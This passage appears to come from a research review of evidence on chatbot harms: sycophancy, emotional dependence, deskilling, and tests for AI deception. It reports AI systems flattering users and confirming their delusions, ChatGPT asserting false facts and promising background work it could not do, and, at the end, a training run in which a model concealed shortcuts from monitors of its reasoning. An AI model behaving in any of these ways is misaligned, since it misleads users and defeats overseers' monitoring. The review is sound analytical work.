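| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were far more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The researchers also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely. Two of them, emotional attachment and reliance, are close to dependence. Severe emotional attachment appeared in 1 in 1,200 conversations, and severe reliance, where the user seems unable to get through the day without Claude, appeared in 1 in 2,500.

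These rates are low, but if they applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for reality distortion.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health, about 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development. Software came up in about 40% of all conversations, so an AI developer that learned mainly from its coding users would be studying the most common use of its product, where this problem is rarest.

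### How the analysis protects privacy

The researchers used a tool called Clio, which lets them study conversations without reading them. A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated those and described briefly what happened in each relevant one. Software then grouped similar descriptions, a model summarised each group, and the researchers read the summaries.

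Users in one group believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Over dozens of exchanges, Claude treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof, with replies like "CONFIRMED". In another group, Claude wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. In conversations with potential for reality distortion, Claude rarely invented facts, and more often agreed too readily with something the user already believed. Users usually asked for Claude's verdict or a script, and seldom pushed back.

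A log analysis can therefore find harms that no one complained about, but privacy protections make it hard for the researchers to check the results. They noticed during development that the summaries didn't always match the conversations behind them. They tested the rating model against human labels on only 50 conversations. It matched the human rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the human in every case except the severe ones.

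The first filter also removed some relevant conversations. In a separate test on 5,000 user-rated conversations, it removed about 12% of those in which the larger model found a moderate or severe problem.

The biggest limitation is that the researchers saw only single transcripts, so they would miss reliance that grows over months. Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in its safeguards, which work mainly on individual exchanges.

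### Whether approval tracks the user's interests

To compare these risk ratings with what users thought, Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to 563,612 conversations in which a user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of these conversations overall, and to a higher percentage of the riskier ones for all three kinds of distortion.

Some conversations contained signs that harm had already happened. In some of these, users had sent a message that Claude wrote, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". These conversations got a thumbs-up less often than average. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average, and most expressed continued belief instead of regret.

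So users' approval seems to follow their interests only when they discover the harm. The result for distorted value judgements is weaker than the others because the researchers had no confirmed case of actual harm for testing that part of the rating system.

Users who rate conversations are a self-selected minority, and they may do so mostly when a conversation was unusually good or bad. A high rating may also be deserved even if the conversation looked risky, because someone in a crisis who feels comforted may have been helped. Logs can't show how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. Experiments that randomly assign people to flattering or neutral advice can answer that question.

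Timing may also explain part of the difference. The thumbs-up rate rose from about 76% in October 2024 to about 84% a year later, and risky conversations also became more common. Because the comparison pools all the months, risky conversations would score above average simply because more of them came from later months, when ratings were higher. The thumbs-up rate averaged 77.8% up to May 2025 and 82.9% after that. If risky conversations were twice as common in the second period, timing alone would raise their average to 80.7%, about one point above the baseline, which could account for a small gap but not a large one.

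Sharma and colleagues also looked for a preference by checking whether topics became more popular in months when they were riskier. For mental health, the correlation was 0.92. But both popularity and risk rose over the same 14 months, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other.

### What training on approval would do

If users prefer risky answers, training on their preferences could produce more such answers. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people will favour, and use its scores as a reward signal. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

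Researchers wrote 360 conversations in which a bad answer could easily mislead the user, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model to pick the best answer from a growing number of candidates. If the model tended to score disempowering answers higher than others, it should have picked them more often as the number of candidates grew, or less often if it tended to score them lower. The share of disempowering answers it picked did not change substantially in either direction.

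In the earlier selection formula, $\beta$ was close to zero for this harm. Choosing answers with higher scores didn't make the problem noticeably worse, but it didn't reduce it either. The test used invented conversations and a grader that sometimes classified nearly identical answers differently. Still, it is better evidence about training than the thumbs-up rates, because it measures what the training signal would select.

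The GPT-4o update had a worse result, possibly because OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, while Anthropic's preference model had also learned to reward honesty. The two cases suggest that training on human approval doesn't always increase hidden harm. The outcome depends on what else the developer rewards and how strongly.

### A rise with several explanations

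The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10% throughout. Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so only the rated ones went back far enough to show a trend. The study's data on all users covers one week, so the year-long trend describes only users who submitted ratings.

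High-risk topics became more common, but the share of risky conversations also rose within those topics, so people bringing Claude more personal problems can't be the whole explanation. Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. If fewer users had broken code to complain about as models improved at coding, personal conversations would make up more of the feedback even if nothing about them had changed.

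If the last explanation is right, it counts against part of the worry about clear feedback. Fixing the obvious faults would have made the less obvious ones easier to find, because they would no longer be a small share of a large number of complaints.

The increase also came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it built up over several months rather than jumping on the release date, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any model. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI models, later simulated conversations with users in mental health crises. Opus 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest models. This makes it more plausible that Opus 4 contributed to the increase, but showing that it did would require evidence that earlier Claude models did better in the same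 simulations.

### Looking for users whose mood gets worse

Sharma and colleagues could find only problems they had defined in advance. OpenAI's method doesn't need problems to be defined first, because it starts from conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. AI models, which Sheahan calls judges, look for faults in these conversations, quote their evidence, score each fault's severity from 0 to 7, and group similar faults together. They read only conversations from users whose settings allow this use of their data.

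Several of the faults would have been hard to predict. One user had just felt an earthquake and asked where it was centred. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake and, when the user objected, insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, which was annoying even though no single reply was wrong.

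These users were unhappy, but they didn't have to know or say what ChatGPT had done wrong. The judge could identify the fault from the conversation, for instance by detecting that two of ChatGPT's claims about its progress contradicted each other.

OpenAI checked whether the judges could rediscover known differences between its models. The judges found that GPT-5 had a less casual tone than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, which matched OpenAI's release notes and comments on social media. This shows that the judges detect real differences, but it is weaker evidence that they find faults nobody has noticed, since people had already noticed these differences.

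The doubled rate of violations of OpenAI's published rules, the *Model Spec*, makes these conversations a good place to look, but most violations are probably elsewhere. Suppose the user's mood gets worse in 5% of conversations. If those are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they contain only

$$\frac{0.05 \times 2}{0.05 \times 2 + 0.95} \approx 9.5\%$$

of all conversations with violations. The other 90% or so come from users whose mood stayed the same or improved.

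For a harm that pleases users, the search is worse than picking conversations at random. For example, a person whose delusion ChatGPT has just confirmed may feel much better. If such a harm is half as likely when the user's mood gets worse, the same 5% of conversations would contain only 2.6% of the cases, whereas a random 5% would contain about 5%.

Harm to someone outside the conversation can also go undetected. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message, possibly part of a romance scam, that asked another person for a gift card. The judge flagged the conversation only because it took the emotional pleas in the message as a sign of the user's own distress. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch.

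Anthropic's method can find harms that please the user, but only those that someone has thought to define. OpenAI's can find faults that nobody has defined if they upset the user. Both methods would miss a harm that pleases users and that no one has thought of.

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of three serious problems in a given week. The table gives its figures. The last column shows how much a GPT-5 update reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards, compared with the August version.

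| Possible signs of | Users per week | Messages | Fall in substandard responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was at least 1.2 million people and 0.07% was at least 560,000. Some people appear in more than one row. The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs, while the user figure includes only explicit ones.

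OpenAI warns that these estimates could change materially, because small errors matter when cases are rare. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are at risk, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will flag about 2,000 users, twice the true number. Stricter rules would remove false alarms but miss more real cases. The rates of severe cases for Claude have the same weakness.

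A weekly rate also doesn't measure dependence well, because dependence lasts and the rate doesn't show whether the same people are attached to ChatGPT from week to week. If the same 1.2 million people are attached every week, the total over a year is 1.2 million. If they are different people each week, the total is about 62 million, most of them attached only briefly. The first case would be far more worrying for the people involved.

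The 80% improvement is also only in ChatGPT's replies. After the update, ChatGPT was more likely to encourage people to spend time with friends, but OpenAI didn't report whether they did so or whether fewer people became attached to it. Independent experts who graded difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Across the mental health topics, the experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts sometimes disagree about what a good answer is.

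A request can look harmless until someone reads it alongside an earlier conversation, so ChatGPT now uses *safety summaries*, short notes about past signs of danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that, in difficult tests involving several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish new figures for how common these conversations are.

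The notes show that a developer can connect a user's conversations over time, as researchers would need to do to study dependence. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited period and uses them only for serious safety concerns, currently suicide, self-harm and violence. It mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, but not emotional reliance. Many people would object to a company keeping notes on how lonely they are, which is a good argument for this restraint. But privacy isn't an absolute barrier to following users, because developers already make exceptions when they think the danger is great enough.

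### What outsiders can check

Almost all the evidence in this section comes from the companies that made the products. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so another developer could apply them to its own logs. But only Anthropic has the conversations behind the Claude figures, and only OpenAI can recalculate the 0.15%. If either company had found something much worse and not published it, outsiders would have little chance of finding out.

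For an evaluation published in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, an outside evaluator, anonymised information about how real users discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce used this to make its 157 simulated users more realistic, then ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and 77 versions of models from several companies. It also published a privacy-preserving dataset on real usage and a template of the agreements it had signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

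Simulation has a clear advantage over logs because researchers can test every model with the same user. But a simulated user has no life outside the conversation, so even with more access, researchers could see only how a model treats someone in distress, not what happens to that person afterwards, such as whether they lose friends.

Outside researchers can also get access too late. Transluce could test older models such as GPT-4o only through the developer interface, because the companies had removed them from their consumer apps. The apps had different safeguards and instructions, so outsiders can no longer reproduce exactly what users experienced.

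Companies are still adding to what they publish. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Parents could hardly have reported the failure in that headline themselves, since a parent who receives no alert will usually assume there was nothing to warn them about.

Outsiders could check much more without reading anyone's conversations. A company could run an independent researcher's rating instructions on its logs and return only the counts, and an auditor could confirm that the sample was fair. Running the same instructions at two companies would show whether their rates differ because of their products or because of how they measure.

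## Trials and long follow-ups of dependence

Researchers can't tell from conversation logs whether a chatbot changed someone's life. They can learn more by randomly assigning people to different chatbots, or to something other than a chatbot, and surveying them over several weeks. Several teams have studied emotional dependence this way. Separate studies test whether people lose skill at tasks they hand over to AI.

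### A chatbot with a warmth dial

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, run mainly by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

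The researchers varied how hard the model tried to befriend people. A *relationship-seeking* model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, gradually reveals more about itself and shows interest in the user. The researchers changed the model's internal activity rather than telling it to behave this way, because participants could have undone an instruction by asking for a different style.

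While a language model processes text, each layer holds a long list of numbers. The researchers used about 16,000 pairs of warm and cold replies to train another list of numbers, called a *steering vector*. Adding the vector to one layer's numbers makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold replies more likely. The trial used five settings: subtract all of the vector, subtract half, leave the model unchanged, add half or add all.

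When simulated users asked the model to change its style, its warmth moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The warmth of models given only written instructions moved by about four points.

The warmer settings also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at the coldest setting the researchers tried to 89% at the warmest, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of settings. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effects of the model's friendliness from the effects of its sycophancy.

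Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one setting, a subject to discuss (emotional topics or UK policy), and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. The range of settings was realistic. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model fell about halfway between the unaltered setting and the moderately warm one.

### Liking fades while wanting grows

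Addiction researchers distinguish *liking* an experience from *wanting* more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants to rate how engaging the model was, from 0 to 100, after every conversation. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points higher in the twentieth. About half of this change came from participants liking the warm versions less, and the rest from their liking the cold ones more. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

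A company that tested these models for one session would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. It would still choose the warm versions after a month of testing, because they were still ahead. If both trends continued in a straight line, the lead would disappear after about 11 more sessions, though nobody has tested that.

The main measure of wanting was *separation distress*, how sad participants felt each week that their conversations were over. It was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with warmer ones. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the model.

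Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so the trial doesn't show attachment building steadily. Some of the sadness may also have been about the end of a paid study that 93% of participants said they enjoyed. But attachment may be hard to see until someone takes the product away. If so, a company that never withdraws its chatbot would have little chance to observe it.

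At the end, participants could say goodbye to the model or leave immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. Warm versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, partly because many users of the coldest version also wanted to say goodbye.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, which they call a signal of dependency formation. This figure is less alarming than it sounds. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two were unrelated. The actual figure is lower because wanting rose less often among people whose liking fell. The classification also counts any change, however small.

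The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. The difference was one more for every 11 people who discussed emotions with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one.

### What a month did to people's health

Growing attachment to a chatbot isn't a problem if people want it more because it is good for them. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. After a month, the warm versions had no detectable effect on either score. The estimates were precise enough that an average effect in either direction larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely.

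Emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower after conversations about emotions than after conversations about politics. The difference is tiny, but someone seeking support would hope for one in the opposite direction.

Everyone in these comparisons used AI. To learn whether daily conversations were better than almost none, Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long group with the single-session group. People who discussed politics every day ended up with slightly better emotional health than people who had one session, while those who discussed emotions did about the same. This suggests that the emotional conversations were more a missed chance to help than a source of harm. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

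Some effects appeared only after a month. Participants who had used a warm version of the AI were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100, and more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious, by about 5 points. Neither effect was detectable among people who had a single session.

A single session may still have had these effects temporarily. The single-session group answered the questions a month after their conversation, when any effects could have faded, while the other group answered at the end of their last session. This difference in timing doesn't apply to the goodbyes, because both groups chose whether to say goodbye right after talking to the model. The model's warmth affected that choice after a month, though unevenly, and had no detectable effect after one session.

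The trial found signs of persistent attachment but no sign that it weakened people's relationships, so it didn't establish dependence in the full sense.

### Three other trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the same length with ChatGPT, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

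People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both use ChatGPT more and feel lonelier by the fourth.

The trial also had no group without AI. Loneliness fell slightly across all participants, and so did time with other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any increase in the first few days.

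Even comparisons between randomly assigned groups are harder to interpret than they look. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the expressive voice led people to use ChatGPT for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. A text user who spent 6.2 minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while an expressive-voice user who did so was typical, so comparing the two loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

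The results of the two four-week trials seem to conflict on personal conversations. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics became less emotionally dependent than people who chose their own topics, while Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance by about 9 points compared with political ones. Much of this difference is probably due to what the trials measured. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance included acting on the model's advice, and people are more likely to get advice they can act on when they discuss their own lives than when they debate government policy.

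A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), did include a group without AI. It assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. People who thought of Replika as more humanlike reported a more positive effect on their relationships, but their scores on the separate social health questionnaire didn't confirm it.

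Replika also wasn't especially habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of Replika users said they had kept using it at least for a while, compared with 62% of those who had been playing word games. This is good evidence that most people who try companion apps don't become dependent on them, but it is less informative about the 6 out of 65 people who were still using Replika at the end of the four weeks.

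With about 78 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was nearly half a standard deviation or larger. That is about seven times the effect that Kirk and colleagues detected for emotional conversations. The lack of an overall effect therefore rules out a large average change in three weeks, but the trial could easily have missed a small one.

Guingrich and Graziano also criticise how others interpret the ChatGPT trial, because the links it found between heavy use and loneliness were very small and might mean little in practice. That criticism is fair for the average participant, who used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day, but it may not hold for people who use a chatbot for hours.

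In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team had 992 people discuss relationship problems with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a model with memory of earlier conversations, some used one with a summary of their answers to a long survey, and the rest used one with no information about them. Changes in how close, competent and useful the model seemed came mostly from repeated use, whichever version people had. Memory also had little effect on liking or health in the four-week UK trial, though it made the model seem more like a friend. Companies often suspect that memory and personalisation create attachment, but given these results, removing memory might prevent less of it than a developer hopes.

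### Flattery and the people outside the conversation

A chatbot can also affect relationships through what it says about other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined a dispute in which most people would think they were in the wrong, and read advice that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that took one of these approaches.

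| Effect of sycophantic advice, compared with critical advice | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic advice 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return to the AI that gave it. Training on thumbs-up feedback would therefore have rewarded the advice that made them less willing to apologise.

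The findings have held up in one extension. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper, reported two experiments with 1,604 people. In the added experiment, some readers were told that the advice came from a human. Those readers trusted the advice more, but sycophancy had the same effect on readers' judgement whether they believed the advice came from a human or an AI.

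The experiments did not compare flattery and criticism with neutral advice, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. So the results could reflect criticism making people more willing to apologise as much as flattery making them less willing. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, and someone who was unwilling then may still apologise a week later.

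*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including a three-week study of a representative American sample. By the end of the three weeks, users of sycophantic AI were almost as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between styles of AI, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

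Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the case of the man with the companion chatbot. People who enjoy their friends' company less may put less effort into it, which is one way he could lose touch with his friends. But three weeks is too short to see whether dissatisfaction leads to lost friendships. The result is also in some tension with the UK trial, where using a warm and fairly sycophantic model for a month had no detectable effect on loneliness or social connection. People may become less satisfied with their friends before their social lives change, or the different questionnaires may explain the difference in results.

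### A year on Character.AI

Only one of these studies followed companion users long enough to see friendships lapse. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and managed to resurvey 439 of them about a year later.

They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they told them about themselves. People who scored high on any of these at the start tended to score high a year later, and people who scored high a year later had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives an *indirect association* between early use and later well-being:

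| Early chatbot use | Indirect association | Direct association |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Companionship | −0.02 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Self-disclosure | −0.02 | −0.04 (not significant) |

The units are standard deviations, so someone whose early use was one standard deviation more intense than average would have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through the indirect route. That difference is too small to notice in an individual. The direct associations are at least as large, but their estimates are less precise and can't be distinguished from zero.

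Zhang and colleagues also tested whether chatbots displace human company. People who used chatbots more at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This fits the displacement theory, but it also fits the theory that unhappy people see less of their friends and turn to chatbots. The study measured all three things at the same time and had no measure of in-person time from the first survey, so the man with the companion chatbot would look the same in these data whether he lost his friends before or after he found it.

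The study couldn't establish cause for two other reasons. Nobody assigned people to use Character.AI, so something else, such as a bereavement, could have both increased their use and lowered their well-being. Everyone had also used it for more than a month before the first survey, and half had used it for more than a year. Any earlier harm was already part of their starting scores, and people who had tried the app and quit were not in the study.

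Only 37% of participants returned, mostly because the researchers could no longer reach the others. Zhang and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and about 60% of the original participants were no longer active there. Of the roughly 478 people they could still reach, about 92% answered.

The participants who returned had been less happy at the start, and had used chatbots less intensively, than those who left the website. Each additional standard deviation of intensity reduced the odds of returning by about 37%, so the study lost a disproportionate number of intensive users, who were the most important to follow.

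Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with a standard method. They estimated each person's chance of returning from their first answers and the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific, then added a term for that chance to the analysis. This can help with differences that the first survey captured, but it is much less reliable for changes that happened afterwards, such as a user becoming so absorbed in Character.AI that he stopped doing surveys.

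### When companions help

The evidence of benefit is about as good as the evidence of harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) is a review by a Harvard Business School researcher who has run several of the experiments. It describes work in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. Over a week, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation but didn't become less lonely overall.

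Longer benefits may depend on what the app is for. De Freitas reports that in a six-week study, a wellness companion for college students improved their well-being and their sense of connection to their university, compared with students who didn't get the app. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial with American students of an app like this. Conversations with an AI coach lead into short exercises drawn from research on well-being, so the conversation isn't an end in itself. A good result for such an app is weak evidence about one that plays a romantic partner.

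The result can also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. In another experiment in De Freitas's review, people who texted a randomly chosen peer every day became less lonely than people who texted a chatbot. The peers had met briefly in person first, which may have given them an advantage. Still, a chatbot could be better than an evening alone and worse than an evening with a friend, so its benefit to any one user may depend on which it replaces.

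### Losing a skill

Dependence can also be practical. Someone may feel no attachment to an AI system but do worse without it. Practical dependence is easier to test for than a lost friendship, because researchers can take the AI away and see how the person performs.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students practised maths problems with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints designed by teachers, or with only their books and notes. They then took an exam without AI.

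| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

A company that looked only at practice scores would have considered the ordinary chatbot a clear success. The students generally didn't think they had learned less, either. In terms of the earlier selection formula, the measured score and the hidden harm rose together for the ordinary chatbot, but the tutoring version had the highest practice score and little or no harm, so whether a visible gain comes with a hidden loss depends on the chatbot's design.

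The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment shows that students learned less that day. It doesn't show that they lost a skill they already had, or that the gap lasted until the end of the year. The tutoring version produced no clear gain on the exam, so even a very large improvement during practice was poor evidence of learning.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, examines whether doctors lose an established skill after working with AI. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software, before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%,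 or by 60 patients per 1,000 (margin of error about 15 to 105).

The doctors may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention. But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found on their own before it was introduced. Unless the software made them worse while they were using it, this suggests that a heavier workload or a different mix of patients explains part of the fall.

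A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to work without the software for several months, then compare how well both groups perform without it. Hospitals already record how often doctors find adenomas, so measuring the outcome would take little extra work. Researchers are much more likely to detect a lost skill in a profession that already records performance than to detect a lapsed friendship.

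### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement over emotional dependence comes from researchers studying different questions. The table gives approximate totals for the time participants spent with the AI.

| Study | Length | Compared with | Time with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | An AI without personal information | 1¼ to 1¾ hours |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same AI | 1¾ to 3¼ hours |
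| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | 2½ hours on average |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | At least 3¼ hours |
| Zhang and colleagues | About a year | Lighter users of the same app | Unknown |

A man who talks to a companion for an hour on 300 evenings a year spends about a hundred times as long with it as the typical participant in these trials. The trials did not find damage to people's social lives, which is reassuring about a few minutes of use a day for a month but is little evidence about use as heavy as his. The length of a trial also matters, apart from the hours of use. If the friendships that chatbot use will eventually end take a year to lapse on average, and the delays follow the exponential pattern described earlier, only about 7% of them would have lapsed after four weeks.

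The participants differ too, since trials recruit paid volunteers, most of whom weren't looking for a companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 110 people who already had an AI companion and gave them a generic chatbot to talk to once a week. By the third week, participants saw it in much the same way as their own companion. Existing users may therefore form attachments more readily than most people in a general sample. That could make them more vulnerable, or it could help them get more comfort from the chatbot.

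Serious cases may be too rare for a trial to detect. At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15% for heightened emotional attachment, a trial with 2,028 people would include about three such users, and even a drastic effect on them would barely change the average. Enlarging a general trial would add few such users, so it would be better to recruit people who are already attached.

Commercial products may also have stronger effects than research models. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that all of them sent manipulative messages when users tried to leave, such as messages that made users feel guilty for abandoning the character. The model in the UK trial had no such feature. The Replika trial used a real product, and most people still stopped, so such manipulation evidently doesn't work on everyone.

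Dropout affects the trials much less than the one-year study. In the UK trial, 91% of the people who had at least one conversation stayed to the end, and the rate didn't differ between versions of the model. In the Replika trial, 85% finished. If 91% of people finish a study and 20% of those say they have lost a friend, the share among everyone who started is between 18% and 27%, depending on how many of the dropouts also lost one. If only 37% finish, the share could be anywhere from 7% to 70%.

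The trials were short and paid people for each week they completed, which helped keep dropout low. Researchers could also pay people for a year, but they would have to assign some of them to a companion that might be damaging their friendships. The UK team monitored participants' welfare throughout and gave them information about relationships with AI at the end. Over a year, such safeguards could prevent some of the harm the trial was meant to measure.

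## Tests for deception: what can be learned when the system may conceal

Testers can't assume that an AI system will answer honestly, because deception is what they are testing for. Deception may also become harder to detect as systems become more capable, so the number of cases a test flags can't show whether a new model is more honest than the last one or just better at hiding its deception.

The most informative experiments are therefore those in which researchers already know the truth, usually because they planted the fault themselves.

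### Errors, tricks and concealment

A false statement is often just a mistake. The ChatGPT user who had felt an earthquake got a confident description of a different one, but nothing suggests that ChatGPT had the right information and withheld it.

A system can also learn to mislead its evaluators without planning to. The simulated robot that only seemed to grasp an object learned that movement because it scored well, without needing any concept of a camera or a judge.

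*Goal-directed concealment* requires more. The system must pursue an objective, use information about who might be watching, and hide what it does because discovery would interfere with that objective. Karnofsky compares this kind of behaviour to Lance Armstrong's doping.

Mistakes, learned tricks and concealment call for different tests. A mistake should disappear once the system has the right information, and a learned trick should fade if evaluators stop rewarding it. Concealment should vary with the apparent chance of getting caught. A single transcript is rarely enough to tell a trick from concealment. For example, if a coding assistant makes a test pass without solving the problem and then reports success, it may only have learned that such reports score well.

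Deception is also different from disobedience. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, includes a chart that places incidents involving AI agents on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, and how deceptive it was. An agent that breaks out of a restricted computing environment has overreached even if it doesn't try to hide what it did.

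### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

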